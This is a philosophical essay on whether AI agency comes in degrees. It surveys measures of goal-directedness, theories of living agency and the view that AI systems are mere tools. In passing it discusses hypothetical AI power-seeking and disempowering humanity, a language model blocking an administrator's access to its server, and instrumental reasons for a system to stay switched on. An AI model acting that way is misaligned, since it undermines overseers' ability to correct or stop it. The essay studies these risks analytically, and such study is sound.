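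Dung's choice of five dimensions is open to dispute, but a longer list wouldn't produce a single scale. If two systems can't be ranked on five dimensions, adding a sixth won't make them rankable, and it can make other pairs unrankable. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook collected properties that philosophers, biologists, psychologists, social scientists and AI researchers associate with agency and reduced them to eight. He kept autonomy and goal-directedness and added reflexivity, embodiment, flexibility, learning, structural coherence (whether a system's parts work together) and temporal coherence (whether its earlier and later actions fit together). He then compared the profile of a video recommender with those of a bacterium, a human and an industrial robot, using rough values for illustration. The recommender scored high on goal-directedness and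 structural coherence, low to moderate on autonomy, and very low on embodiment and reflexivity. Its profile had a different shape from the other three, so it wasn't a smaller version of any of them.

The scores are also open to dispute. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, attribute basic agency to a bacterium but not to current AI systems, including language models, because an AI system optimises for outcomes that other people specified, while a bacterium's activity serves its own survival. Dung holds that the origin of a goal doesn't matter. He wants the question of whether a designed system can be an agent to be settled by investigation, so his definition does not require an evolutionary or biological origin. A chatbot therefore has a low place in the space of agents on Dung's account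 and no place on Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore's, although nobody disputes what it does.

A defender of premise 1 could add up weighted scores for each dimension to get a single ranking, as people often do with different abilities, but the order would depend on the weights. Someone who cares about self-maintenance would weight autonomy heavily and put the bacterium above the chess engine, while someone who cares about strategy would reverse them. Levin's persuadability scale needs no weights, but it doesn't rank systems by how well they pursue goals.

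Agency still comes in degrees, because each of its dimensions does. But it has several dimensions, so cells, animals and AI systems don't fall along a single line. AI systems have had combinations of levels on these dimensions that no organism has ever had.

### A floor under the scale

Dung's account also has a lowest point. He holds that a system without minimal goal-directedness has none of the other four dimensions either, and is not an agent. A table is not an agent because it doesn't do anything. A pocket calculator does calculations, but it isn't an agent either. It doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state, so saying that it wants to get its calculations right doesn't help anyone predict what it does.

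Dung's example of a robot that picks its movements at random shows most clearly why he treats goal-directedness as the minimum requirement for agency. He gives the robot a zero on every dimension because its movements serve no purpose. It might seem to have autonomy and efficacy, since it needs no prompting and can knock things over without help, but Dung argues that real independence from outside control requires independently pursued goals.

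Agency can come in degrees even if some things have none, just as wealth comes in degrees though some people have no money. This does little to help an opponent of premise 2. In Dung's view, minimal goal-directedness consists in a pattern of behaviour, so a system with that pattern actually has minimal goals. The line between no agency and some is also far too low to mark where danger begins, since every bacterium is above it.

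### The dimensions that matter for power-seeking

Dung argues, more speculatively, that four of the five dimensions affect how far an AI system might seek power at people's expense. He assumes that the risk comes from systems that are both highly intelligent and agents, and admits that this assumption is controversial.

Goal-directedness is necessary because a system whose behaviour has no aim won't systematically seek resources. Autonomy matters because a system that depends on prompts can't keep acquiring resources against its prompters' wishes once they notice. Learning from experience matters because a system without it couldn't stay at odds with its designers for long. A system without efficacy needs people to carry out its actions, and they can stop when they see that it is working against them. Planning matters because disempowering humanity would probably take a long series of steps,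 which a system that can't follow a long plan is unlikely to complete.

Dung leaves intentionality out because it could make a system either more or less dangerous. A system that reflects on its goals and revises them may be harder to predict and control. But some philosophers have argued that such a system would be less prone to dangerous power-seeking, presumably because it could reconsider a bad goal.

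A system without autonomy or efficacy isn't necessarily safe. People could use it to suppress or kill others, it could cause great harm by deceiving the people it talks to, and it might find ways to become more autonomous and efficacious over time. I think these exceptions are the weak point in the case for treating low scores as reassuring, because a persuasive chatbot has no efficacy by Dung's definition as long as a person carries out the actions.

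Premise 3 therefore needs rewriting. The four dimensions work in combination, so a large rise in planning may add little danger while the system can't act, and a small rise in efficacy may add a lot once it can plan. A modest version of the premise would be that if two systems are equally intelligent, and one has at least as much of all four dimensions and more of at least one, that system is more dangerous. This version wouldn't rank pairs that Dung's rule can't order.

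Crook's argument casts doubt even on the modest version. People recognise agents by visible features such as a body, self-started movement and steady behaviour over time. But an agent can also be hard to deal with because of things people can't see, such as how well it learns and how flexibly it pursues its goals. A jogger who meets a growling dog slows down or takes another route. Someone scrolling through recommended videos has no such warning, although the system behind them may be pursuing watch time at the expense of sleep or work that the viewer cares about more. Crook thinks this mismatch helps to explain digital addiction. If he is right, a system can be more harmful because it scores low on some dimensions of agency, and giving it a body might put its users on their guard. These harms are much smaller than a loss of control, and a system that plans for months might be dangerous even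 if people recognised it as an agent, but premise 3 covers danger of every kind.

### Whether agency is a natural kind

The philosopher SJ Beard makes a more radical objection in a post on the forum LessWrong, arguing that agency is not a natural kind. For Beard, a natural kind is a category that reflects how the world is and not just what interests us. Either a clear boundary separates its members from everything else, or there is one clear property that everything has to some extent. Beard thinks agency meets neither condition. If Beard is right, the step view and premise 1 are both wrong.

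Beard took the idea from Derek Parfit's account of personal identity. According to Parfit, whether someone is the same person as before is a question about other facts, such as how their memories and character connect over time, and once we know those facts, there is nothing further to find out. Beard suggests that questions about a system's agency are likewise questions about how it makes decisions and acts on them. The word "agent" summarises the answers well when people deal with one another, but it may suggest false answers when applied to an AI system.

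Beard is mostly worried about the suggestion that a real agent maximises utility and that all others are imperfect agents on the way there. The usual argument for this is that an agent without consistent preferences can be led through a series of trades that leaves it back where it started but poorer. Beard answers with someone who prefers being a good writer to being a bad one, and a good lawyer to a bad one, but has no preference between good writer and good lawyer. This person can avoid exploitation without a single ranking of all outcomes, by refusing to swap careers for anything that isn't strictly better.

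Commenters on the post raised two good objections. One was that a concept useful in scientific explanation is as natural a kind as most others in biology, so Beard may be holding agency to a standard that few concepts meet. Beard largely accepts this and adds that "natural kind" is probably not a natural kind either. The other was that companies have strong economic reasons to build systems that pursue goals, however philosophers define "agency".

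The objection about incentives does not refute Beard's main point, because Beard agrees that thinking in terms of goals helps people foresee problems. The physicist Leo Szilard reportedly told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule trying to kick them. This was useful advice, and it did not change how uranium behaves. But descriptions of AI systems as relentless goal-pursuers can enter their training text or influence how developers train them, and so help make the systems behave as described.

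For the four-premise argument, we should ask about the particular facts that "agency" summarises, such as whether a system makes long plans or can act without approval. These questions can have clear answers even if there is no answer to how much agency the system has.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Researchers have done more to quantify goal-directedness than any other dimension of agency. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) turned Dennett's idea into a formula. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), defines a system as goal-directed toward something to the extent that one can predict its choices by assuming it pursues that thing.

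To calculate it, one starts with a utility function *U*, which gives each outcome a value according to the suspected goal. For every average level of success that is possible, from the worst to the best, one finds the behaviour that achieves this level and is otherwise as random as possible. ("Entropy" is a measure of randomness.) Each of these model behaviours therefore assumes a goal and a degree of competence and nothing else. One then picks the model that best predicts the system's actual choices and compares its predictions with blind guessing:

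$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{*}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{*}(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

Here π is the system's actual behaviour, and π* ranges over the model behaviours. *D* is each decision, Pa*ᴅ* is whatever directly influences that decision, and |dom(*D*)| is the number of options. The first logarithm is high when the model gave a high probability to the system's choice. The second is what a blind guesser would score. E is the average over what the system actually does. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

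The standard example is a mouse in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end, equally likely to be the left or the right. The mouse sees the cheese and goes one way. Suppose it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best model also gives the cheese side a probability of 80%, and the average logarithm of its prediction is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A blind guesser gives each side 50%, for an average of ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference is 0.19 nats. If the mouse always goes to the cheese, it is perfectly predictable, so the model's average is 0 and the difference is 0.69 nats. If it goes there half the time, the difference is zero, because knowing where the cheese is doesn't help predict where the mouse will go.

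| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Goal-directedness toward the cheese, in nats |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.02 |
| 70% | 0.08 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

The score rises slowly at first and quickly toward the end, but it never jumps. The same formula gives 0.19 to a mouse that goes to the cheese only 20% of the time, since a mouse that avoids cheese is just as predictable as one that seeks it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases.

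Rescaling the utility function doesn't affect the score, and a system always scores zero for outcomes it can't influence. The maximum score depends on the size of the problem, because each additional choice is another chance to see evidence of a goal. A perfect mouse that makes one choice scores 0.69, while a mouse that is right 80% of the time at ten separate junctions of the same kind scores about 1.9. This makes sense if the score measures the strength of the evidence, but it makes the score a poor way to rank mice, and a worse way to rank a mouse against a chess engine.

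MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on simulated players that had to reach a goal square on a small grid without being blown off a cliff by gusts of wind. As they made the players choose at random more often, the scores fell toward zero. When they made the task easier by enlarging the goal area, an optimal player's score also fell, because doing well at an easy task is weak evidence of trying. When they instead let the program search for whichever goal best explained the player's moves, the score stayed high, because the player always headed for the nearest goal squares, and this narrower goal fitted its behaviour better.

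This search for an unknown goal matters most for safety, since we don't need a measure to know that a chess engine is trying to win. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a recommender system that may be trying to change its users' preferences in a way nobody has identified. They also prove that if a system can affect next week's state only through tomorrow's, it must look at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward next week's. An observer can therefore find signs of a long-term goal without waiting to see the outcome. The reverse doesn't hold, because a system that steers tomorrow's state may have no goal for next week.

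The measure has serious limits, most of which MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge. It requires the ability to run different behaviours in the system's environment, and the calculation may be infeasible for large problems. The result also depends heavily on which outcomes one examines. Any system that behaves predictably is maximally goal-directed toward its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes would reveal little. If a system is pursuing something that nobody thought to include, its score may be misleadingly low.

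### Having an ability and using it

A low score can mean that a system rarely pursues a goal or that it pursues the goal but is bad at reaching it. Imagine two mice that each get the cheese 60% of the time. One has a blocked nose and always follows the faint smell it gets. The other has a normal sense of smell but usually wanders. An observer who records only where the cheese was and which way each mouse went will give both mice a score of 0.02 nats.

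Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, propose a measure that separates the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{result of random choices}}{\text{result with full use of abilities}-\text{result of random choices}}$$

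A system scores 0 if it did no better than chance and 1 if it did as well as its abilities allow. The mouse with the blocked nose scores 1. If getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it −1, the healthy mouse scores 0.2. So two measures that are both called goal-directedness can disagree about which of two systems has more of it, even when there is only one goal and one choice.

The difficulty is finding out what a system could have done. Everitt and colleagues broke larger tasks into parts, tested a language model on each part alone, and used the results to simulate how well it would do on the whole task if it did each part as well as it had alone. All the tasks took place in a text world of three to five wooden blocks. The model could measure a block's height any number of times, but each measurement was off by a random amount, typically around a tenth of the height.

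Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each model 30 times on every combination of task and number of blocks. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, which required careful measuring. In another, it knew the blocks' heights and had to divide them into two towers as equal in height as possible, which required thought. In a third, it had to build the towers while one action in five went wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The last task combined all these demands.

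Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities, and none did so with certainty where they had to measure the blocks themselves. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, remarked that it should probably measure again, and then built a worse tower than it could have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use.

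The scores measured how fully each model used its abilities, not just how well it did. No model did the building task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored very high on it because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they could follow building instructions almost perfectly but did no better than the others when they also had to decide what to build. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. With a few exceptions, the order was also similar when Everitt and colleagues measured how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the tendency to use its abilities depends on the model and not just on the task. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but encouragement still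 didn't bring it up to its full ability.

All of these models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering, the kind today's agents are built on, because these often made up the environment's replies. A deeper limit for questions about danger is that the method measures only how hard a model works at the goal in its instructions, so a model that neglected its task to pursue something else would get a low score.

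A high goal-directedness score isn't in itself a sign of danger. Everitt and colleagues regard excessive goal-directedness as a prerequisite for using harmful means to reach a long-term goal, but they also point out that many ethical principles rely on partial goal-directedness, such as making money but not by fraud. A model that could cheat but doesn't would score below 1 on a task where cheating helps, and people should want this behaviour.

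### Whether the goal is in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, which is a relation between the two rather than a property of the system.

Some of their arguments concern odd cases. If there is no cheese in the grid, no strategy is better than any other, and wandering at random looks the same as looking for cheese. If a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, the mouse again can't be told apart from a black-hole collector. These cases do little damage. MEG gives zero where a system can't affect the outcome, and zero means that there is no evidence of a goal, which is correct. (Rajcic and Søgaard concede that the score is zero, but object that all behaviours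 then count as equally goal-directed.)

They have a better argument about how finely to specify a goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or only to stop being hungry. Similarly, in one of their AI examples, a language model that blocks an administrator's access to its server might be protecting itself from changes, finishing a task that the administrator would interrupt, or securing the server against everyone. These goals would produce the same behaviour that day but different behaviour later. Experiments can distinguish some of these goals, for example by swapping the cheese for a different kind or feeding the mouse first. But there will always be more ways to specify the goal than experiments to tell them apart.

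Their argument about multiple decision-makers is the most serious one for AI agents. MEG treats the mouse as the only decision-maker in an environment that doesn't respond to its reasoning. With two mice, the best choice for each depends on what the other does, and each may have to guess what the other expects it to do. Game theory offers methods for such cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. AI agents work with people and other agents, so MEG is hardest to use in the cases people most want to measure.

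Looking inside the system might avoid these problems, but one attempt failed. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and then trained a second program to tell from a network's internal weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not encoded in a recognisable form, because many different arrangements of weights can serve the same goal. The evidence for this is thin, since these networks only put data points into categories and don't pursue anything, and another method of reading the weights might have succeeded.

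None of this implies that goals exist only in the observer's mind. Two observers who choose the same outcomes and environment will calculate the same MEG score, and they can be wrong about what the system does next. Dung, who also starts from Dennett, holds that minimal goal-directedness consists in objective patterns of behaviour, which the intentional stance merely reveals. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept that the measures can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and keep to suitable cases. They would rather observe AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents, though they admit that a simulation may not match how people will later use the systems.

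If Rajcic and Søgaard are right, premise 2 of the four-premise argument looks safer, because there is no fact about real goals that a line could mark. But premise 1 looks weaker, because it treats agency as a property that systems have in different amounts. On their view, those amounts belong to a system and a model together, not to the system alone.

### Whether the measures show a dividing line

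Neither measure shows a point between its extremes where real goals might begin. MEG has a natural minimum at zero, and the measure used by Everitt and colleagues has natural marks at 0 and 1, but both are otherwise continuous. This supports the graded view much less than it seems to, because MEG's formula converts frequencies into scores smoothly, so mice would get a smooth range of scores even if some had real goals and others didn't.

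Some measures are designed to draw a line. MacDermott and colleagues contrast their measure with an earlier test by Kenton and colleagues, which sorts systems into agents and non-agents without measuring degrees of agency. A related method by Orseau and colleagues gives the probability that a system is better described as an agent than as "just a device".

MEG can also jump for reasons unrelated to goals. Two systems that differ only in their first move may end up in different parts of an environment, and MacDermott and colleagues note that their scores can then differ by any amount. If a model's score rose suddenly as developers updated it, the rise would need careful checking before anyone concluded that the model had acquired a goal.

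To show that a natural line exists, researchers would need to measure a great many systems in the same way and find a gap, with plenty of systems on either side and almost none between. Eight language models from three companies are too few and too similar to show this. Everitt and colleagues say that their measurement, which covers only language models, ideally needs hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains before it can count as well established.

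Efficacy has the clearest break of the scales in this section. By Dung's definition, a chatbot has no efficacy if its words have no effect until a person acts on them. It gains some once somebody connects it to a web browser and a payment card, which can be done in an afternoon without changing the model or whatever goals it has.

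## The view that AI systems are mere tools

If it takes only an afternoon to turn a chatbot into something that shops online, the model may seem to be just a tool, and anything resembling a goal may seem to come from the people who connected it to the browser. On this view, a continuum of agency may well run from bacteria to people, but AI systems aren't on it.

People who call AI systems tools may be making any of three claims. One is that an AI system does nothing until somebody prompts it. Another is that its purposes come from its designers and users, while organisms have purposes of their own. The last is that AI is a technology like electricity, and people decide how much independence to give it. One of these claims can be false while the others are true. A robot vacuum cleaner that starts itself when it finds dust doesn't wait for a prompt, but its purpose is still its owner's, and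 the owner can still put it away.

### Acting only when prompted

The premises of the argument from prompting are that anything that pursues goals can start acting by itself and that AI systems can't. The second premise was a fair description of the first popular chatbots, and it is why Dung considers chatbots to have no autonomy.

AI agents have greatly weakened the argument that AI systems are mere tools because they act only when prompted. A user may type one sentence asking an agent to fix a bug. The software around the model then runs whatever command the model chooses, adds the result to the model's input, and calls the model again, perhaps hundreds of times over several hours. Each call is technically a prompt, but most of its content comes from the agent's own earlier actions. It is also roughly true that a bacterium acts only when a molecule hits one of its receptors, but that tells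 us little about whether it has goals.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use the example of a driverless taxi. The passenger names a destination, and the taxi works out the rest. Nobody would use a taxi that needed instructions for every turn, and in an emergency the taxi has no time to consult anyone. The freedom that makes the taxi useful also reduces people's control over it.

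Chai and Railton accept that people still set most of the goals of today's AI agents, and that the agents choose only their sub-goals and plans. This supports the tool view less than it seems to, because instrumental convergence is a claim about sub-goals, and an agent that can choose only how to pursue its goals is still free enough to seek power.

Prompts still matter for safety because they make a system stop and wait. If it stops after every answer, a person can check that answer before anything else happens. Those opportunities become less frequent as tasks get longer, and no particular task length marks the point where a tool becomes something else.

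### Borrowed goals and living things

The claim that AI systems borrow their goals has a much more developed argument behind it. Johannes Jaeger, who works on the philosophy of biology in Vienna, gives a forceful version in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023). He thinks the term "AI agent" is a misnomer, and his argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A system has goals of its own only if it has to produce and maintain itself in order to exist.
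2. Organisms do this, from bacteria to humans, and algorithms don't.
3. A system without goals of its own acts on behalf of something that has them, or doesn't act at all.
4. So AI systems are tools, however capable they become.

He also considers it "extremely unlikely" that an autonomous AI system with general intelligence will escape its makers' control, and he would rather people worried about how narrow AI affects human behaviour.

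In the 1970s, the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the idea of self-production, which they named autopoiesis. A living cell makes its own proteins and fats. The proteins fold correctly only if the inside of the cell has the right chemistry, and that chemistry depends on a membrane and transport proteins that the cell also makes. Each part helps to produce the conditions for the others. If this stops for long, the cell falls apart. A candle flame also lasts only as long as energy flows through it, but it doesn't make its own wick. A cell can therefore succeed or fail at keeping itself going, and nobody had to give it that aim. Sugar is good for the cell and poison is bad for it. Nothing is good or bad for a computer file in this way, since someone can store it, delete it and reload it without loss.

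Maturana and Varela's early work described living things as machines without purposes, and treated purpose as something that observers read into them. Varela later changed his mind, and others turned self-production into a theory of agency. The most influential version is *Defining Agency* (2009), by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde. It defines an agent as a system that marks itself off from its surroundings, is the source of its own activity, and regulates that activity by norms that come from its own need to persist. Falling down the stairs fails the second condition because the person isn't the source of the movement, while a tremor meets that condition but fails the third because the person doesn't regulate it by any norm.

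Jaeger has two further reasons for denying that algorithms are agents. The first is embodiment. Engineers keep software and hardware apart so that one computer can run many programs, whereas a cell's genes code for the enzymes that read them. An algorithm can therefore affect the world only by influencing its users or through devices that other people have attached to it. The second is that organisms live in what he calls a large world, where most problems are not defined in advance. An organism has to work out what is relevant before it can solve them. He argues that no algorithm can do this in general, because a search for the relevant features needs a well-defined set of possibilities, and defining that set means already knowing what is relevant. An algorithm never has to work out what is relevant, because its code and data make up its whole world and everything in them is explicit.

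The point about embodiment is now a weak reason for calm, because people routinely connect language models to browsers, code editors and bank accounts. The point about large worlds has held up better. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a widening gap between AI agents' performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers that frontier agents wrote. Jaeger makes a much stronger claim, that no amount of data or computing power could close the gap. But his own example of an organism that deals with relevance is a bacterium that tells nutrients from toxins. Natural selection gave the bacterium a mechanism for doing this, and it isn't obvious why training couldn't produce a mechanism that does the same kind of job.

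Levin's question about what is so special about proteins is a good reply to anyone who thinks goals require living material. It is a weaker reply to Jaeger, who agrees that living and non-living matter differ in organisation, not ingredients. Levin and Jaeger disagree about whether a machine could have the right organisation, and whether anything without it should count as having goals. Jaeger grants that computer scientists have long been able to simulate self-producing processes, but he doubts that a simulation would be alive and notes that nobody builds current AI on these principles.

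### Where a theory of living agency puts the threshold

Not everyone who grounds agency in self-maintenance thinks agency is all-or-nothing. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, want to replace the single verdict on whether a system is an agent with several conditions that researchers can test separately. They object that Maturana and Varela treat agency as something that comes with life and needs no further explanation. They also argue that Barandiaran and colleagues are too permissive in identifying agency with robust self-stabilisation, since a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat can all recover from disturbances.

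In their scheme, a system is autonomous if it regenerates the structures that keep it going. It is goal-directed, in a narrower sense than the one used so far, if its organisation favours the states in which it survives. It becomes an agent when it chooses among possible ways of dealing with its surroundings based on what might happen, using sensing and control structures that it has produced and can revise. An ordinary thermostat does not qualify because an engineer chose its sensor, its switch and what counts as success.

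One proposed test, the Semantic Closure Index, measures how far a system makes its own "interpreters". These are the parts that turn a signal into an effect, such as the receptors through which a bacterium's surroundings change how it swims.

$$\mathrm{SCI}=\frac{\sum_i W(i)\,\chi_{\text{internal}}(i)\,\chi_{\text{functional}}(i)}{\sum_i W(i)}$$

Here *W*(*i*) is how much interpreter *i* matters to the system's survival. The first χ is 1 if the system itself produces or maintains the interpreter, and the second is 1 if disturbing the interpreter disrupts the link between sensing and acting. Each is otherwise 0. A bacterium that builds all its own receptors scores close to 1. Suppose an AI agent has three equally important interpreters: the model, the software that carries out its commands, and the computer. If companies supply and maintain all three, the agent scores 0. If the agent began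 writing and repairing its own command software, it would score 1/3.

López-Díaz and Gershenson say that no single index is enough, and their proposed tests lack a body of results. They expect conventional machines to combine high skill with a low score on this index. A current AI system, they argue, may be very good at its tasks without having a stake in its own survival or having built the structures that make success meaningful to it. But they don't think this is permanent, and they want engineers to try building "neomachines", constructed systems that partly produce and revise their own ways of sensing and acting. If such machines are possible, "AI systems are tools" describes only present systems, and the borrowed-goals argument becomes a version of the step view in which AI is still some distance from the step.

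Human goals pose a problem for this whole tradition. Jaeger treats staying alive as an organism's primary goal, and explains most self-sacrifice as serving relatives or other members of the species. But people also compose music and play chess, and some give their lives for causes that don't help their relatives. The need to survive may explain why some beings have goals, but it doesn't explain what those goals are. So it is fair to ask why a system that pursues the same things without needing to survive would only seem to have goals.

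### A torpedo with a borrowed goal

If Jaeger is right, AI systems have only borrowed goals. Whether that makes them safe is a separate question, which a weapon from the Second World War helps to answer.

In 1943 the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow published *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, one of the founding texts of cybernetics. They wanted to discuss purpose without discussing minds, so they classified things by behaviour alone. They called behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed toward a final state in which the thing stands in some definite relation to something else. A clock serves its owner's purposes, but its movement isn't directed toward any final state. A gun serves the shooter's purpose, but the shooter can also fire it at random. By contrast, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called a target-seeking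 torpedo intrinsically purposeful.

A torpedo that homes on sound might have an underwater microphone on each side of its nose. When the noise of a ship's propellers is louder on the left, the rudder turns the torpedo left until the noise is equal on both sides. Keeping the noise equal is a goal in Levin's cybernetic sense, and if the ship turns, the torpedo turns too. The 1943 paper also grades such systems by how well they predict. A cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be, and a torpedo that extrapolated the ship's course would likewise aim ahead of it.

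By Jaeger's standard, the torpedo has no goal of its own. Engineers chose its target, it doesn't maintain itself, and it has no stake in the outcome. All this is true, but it doesn't help a captain protect the ship. A captain who treated the torpedo as seeking noise would know to tow a noisemaker some way behind the ship, as Allied crews did during the war.

The torpedo also doesn't do exactly what the navy wanted. The navy wanted enemy ships sunk, but the torpedo steers toward the loudest noise of a certain kind. That noise usually comes from an enemy ship, but if the submarine that fired the torpedo is the loudest thing nearby, the torpedo may come back. This would happen because its designers gave it an imperfect copy of their goal, not because it had rebelled or developed a goal of its own. In 1960, Wiener warned more generally that people who can't easily interfere with a machine once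 it is running had better be sure that they have given it the purpose they really want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

To conclude that AI systems are safe because they have no goals of their own, one must also assume that the goals people give them will stay true to those people's wishes, and that people can always take those goals back. The fact that a goal came from people doesn't guarantee this, and neither does Jaeger's observation that machines have no innate drive to preserve themselves. A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't fetch the coffee otherwise, and that reason is no weaker when the wish for coffee is someone else's.

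The origin of a goal does affect danger in one way, though. An organism aims to stay alive for as long as it lives, whereas a borrowed goal can expire, as the torpedo's does when it hits something or runs out of power. A system whose only reasons to keep operating come from its task has none once the task ends. People can use this by giving AI agents tasks that end. It is also a reason to be wary of neomachines, which would aim to keep themselves going with no natural end.

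The torpedo shows that a machine can kill by pursuing a goal its designers gave it, but it doesn't show that such goals lead to a loss of control. A torpedo doesn't look for more fuel or hide from the people who want to recall it, because it can't plan and can act only in water. These limits don't depend on where its goal came from.

It would also be a mistake to wait until an AI system has goals of its own, in the self-maintenance sense, before treating it as a possible danger. A system that scored high on the Semantic Closure Index would maintain its own hardware and software without help, and by then people might already have lost the easiest ways of stopping it.

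### Autonomy as something people grant

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a tool view that doesn't depend on any theory of goals. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future, and recommend how to treat it.

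Narayanan and Kapoor start from the difference between inventing an AI method, building a product with it, and getting people to use the product. Each happens at its own pace, so they expect the largest effects on the economy and society to take decades. In the meantime, organisations decide what to hand over to AI, and controlling it becomes a growing part of people's jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that AI is itself an agent in determining its future. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan says that people have a lot of "collective agency" in shaping how AI changes professions, the economy and democracy.

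Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that there is a sharp threshold, but they argue from slow adoption rather than from a continuum between cells and AI. *At a glance*, the index of their essays at AI as Normal Technology, summarizes one from 2025 as saying that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. They reason that slow adoption spreads out the effects of even a sudden advance in the laboratory. This argument is compatible with any view about whether AI systems have goals.

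Their recent statements put more weight on a possible exception. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine learning researchers, Narayanan says the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. Kapoor and colleagues now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They plan to measure progress toward self-improvement, and they describe alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, as one part of a broad set of defences. They want resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to become central. Narayanan and Kapoor had already defended resilience in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), against a critic who wanted governments to be able to restrict what AI companies release.

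The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of these claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough without alignment. The dispute about control matters most here. Control is mostly a matter of good engineering if AI systems have no goals that could conflict with people's, but if they might have such goals, even borrowed ones, it has to work against a system that may be trying to evade it.

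An older debate is about whether people would choose to keep AI as a tool even if they could. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised researchers who assumed that advanced AI would take the form of an agent. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and displays it, but leaves the driver free to ignore it. An agent would also drive there. Karnofsky suggested that even a very powerful AI system could be a "tool AI", which shows people its results and leaves them to act.

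Gwern Branwen replied in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, with two arguments. The first is about speed and cost. A trading firm whose staff approve every trade will lose to a firm whose program trades by itself, so competition rewards firms that remove human approval. The second is that acting makes a system more capable, because a system that can choose which data to look at, which experiments to run and where to spend its computing power will learn faster than one that can't. Chai and Railton illustrate the second argument with AlphaZero, whose developers argued that it became better at chess and Go as they removed human input and let it learn by playing against itself.

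Events have supported Gwern's argument. Chai and Railton cite a survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99% of 1,000 developers of business AI were exploring or developing AI agents. "Exploring" can mean very little, and IBM sells AI to businesses, but companies were plainly not holding back from agents out of caution. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that pressure to grant AI autonomy doesn't force people to do so, and that they sometimes refuse. Some people resist self-driving cars, for example, although Kapoor and colleagues consider this resistance misguided because they regard the cars as safer than human drivers.

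People decide how much autonomy AI systems get, but they have more control over this individually than collectively. A company that keeps its AI systems as tools may simply lose business to one that doesn't, and the result can be a degree of autonomy that nobody would have chosen for the world as a whole. Laws and shared standards can change this, so Narayanan's appeal to collective agency has some basis. But people have to organise to exercise that agency, and in the meantime autonomy can grow a long way without any single decision that looks momentous.

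### Responsibility and design

The tool view is strongest on who should be held responsible for what an AI system does. Jaeger points out that people supply every algorithm's objectives, its data and the environment it runs in. A company that blames its AI agent for a bad decision ignores the people who built the agent, gave it access and chose not to supervise it.

People can hold the makers and owners of AI systems responsible without denying that the systems have goals. A dog wants things, and its owner is still liable if it bites the postman. An AI agent is in one way more like a dog than a hammer, because a person swinging a hammer can foresee where it will land, while someone who gives an agent a one-line task can't foresee the steps it will take. If responsibility should follow what people can foresee and prevent, the companies that design and deploy agents bear a larger share of it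 than the makers of a simple tool would.

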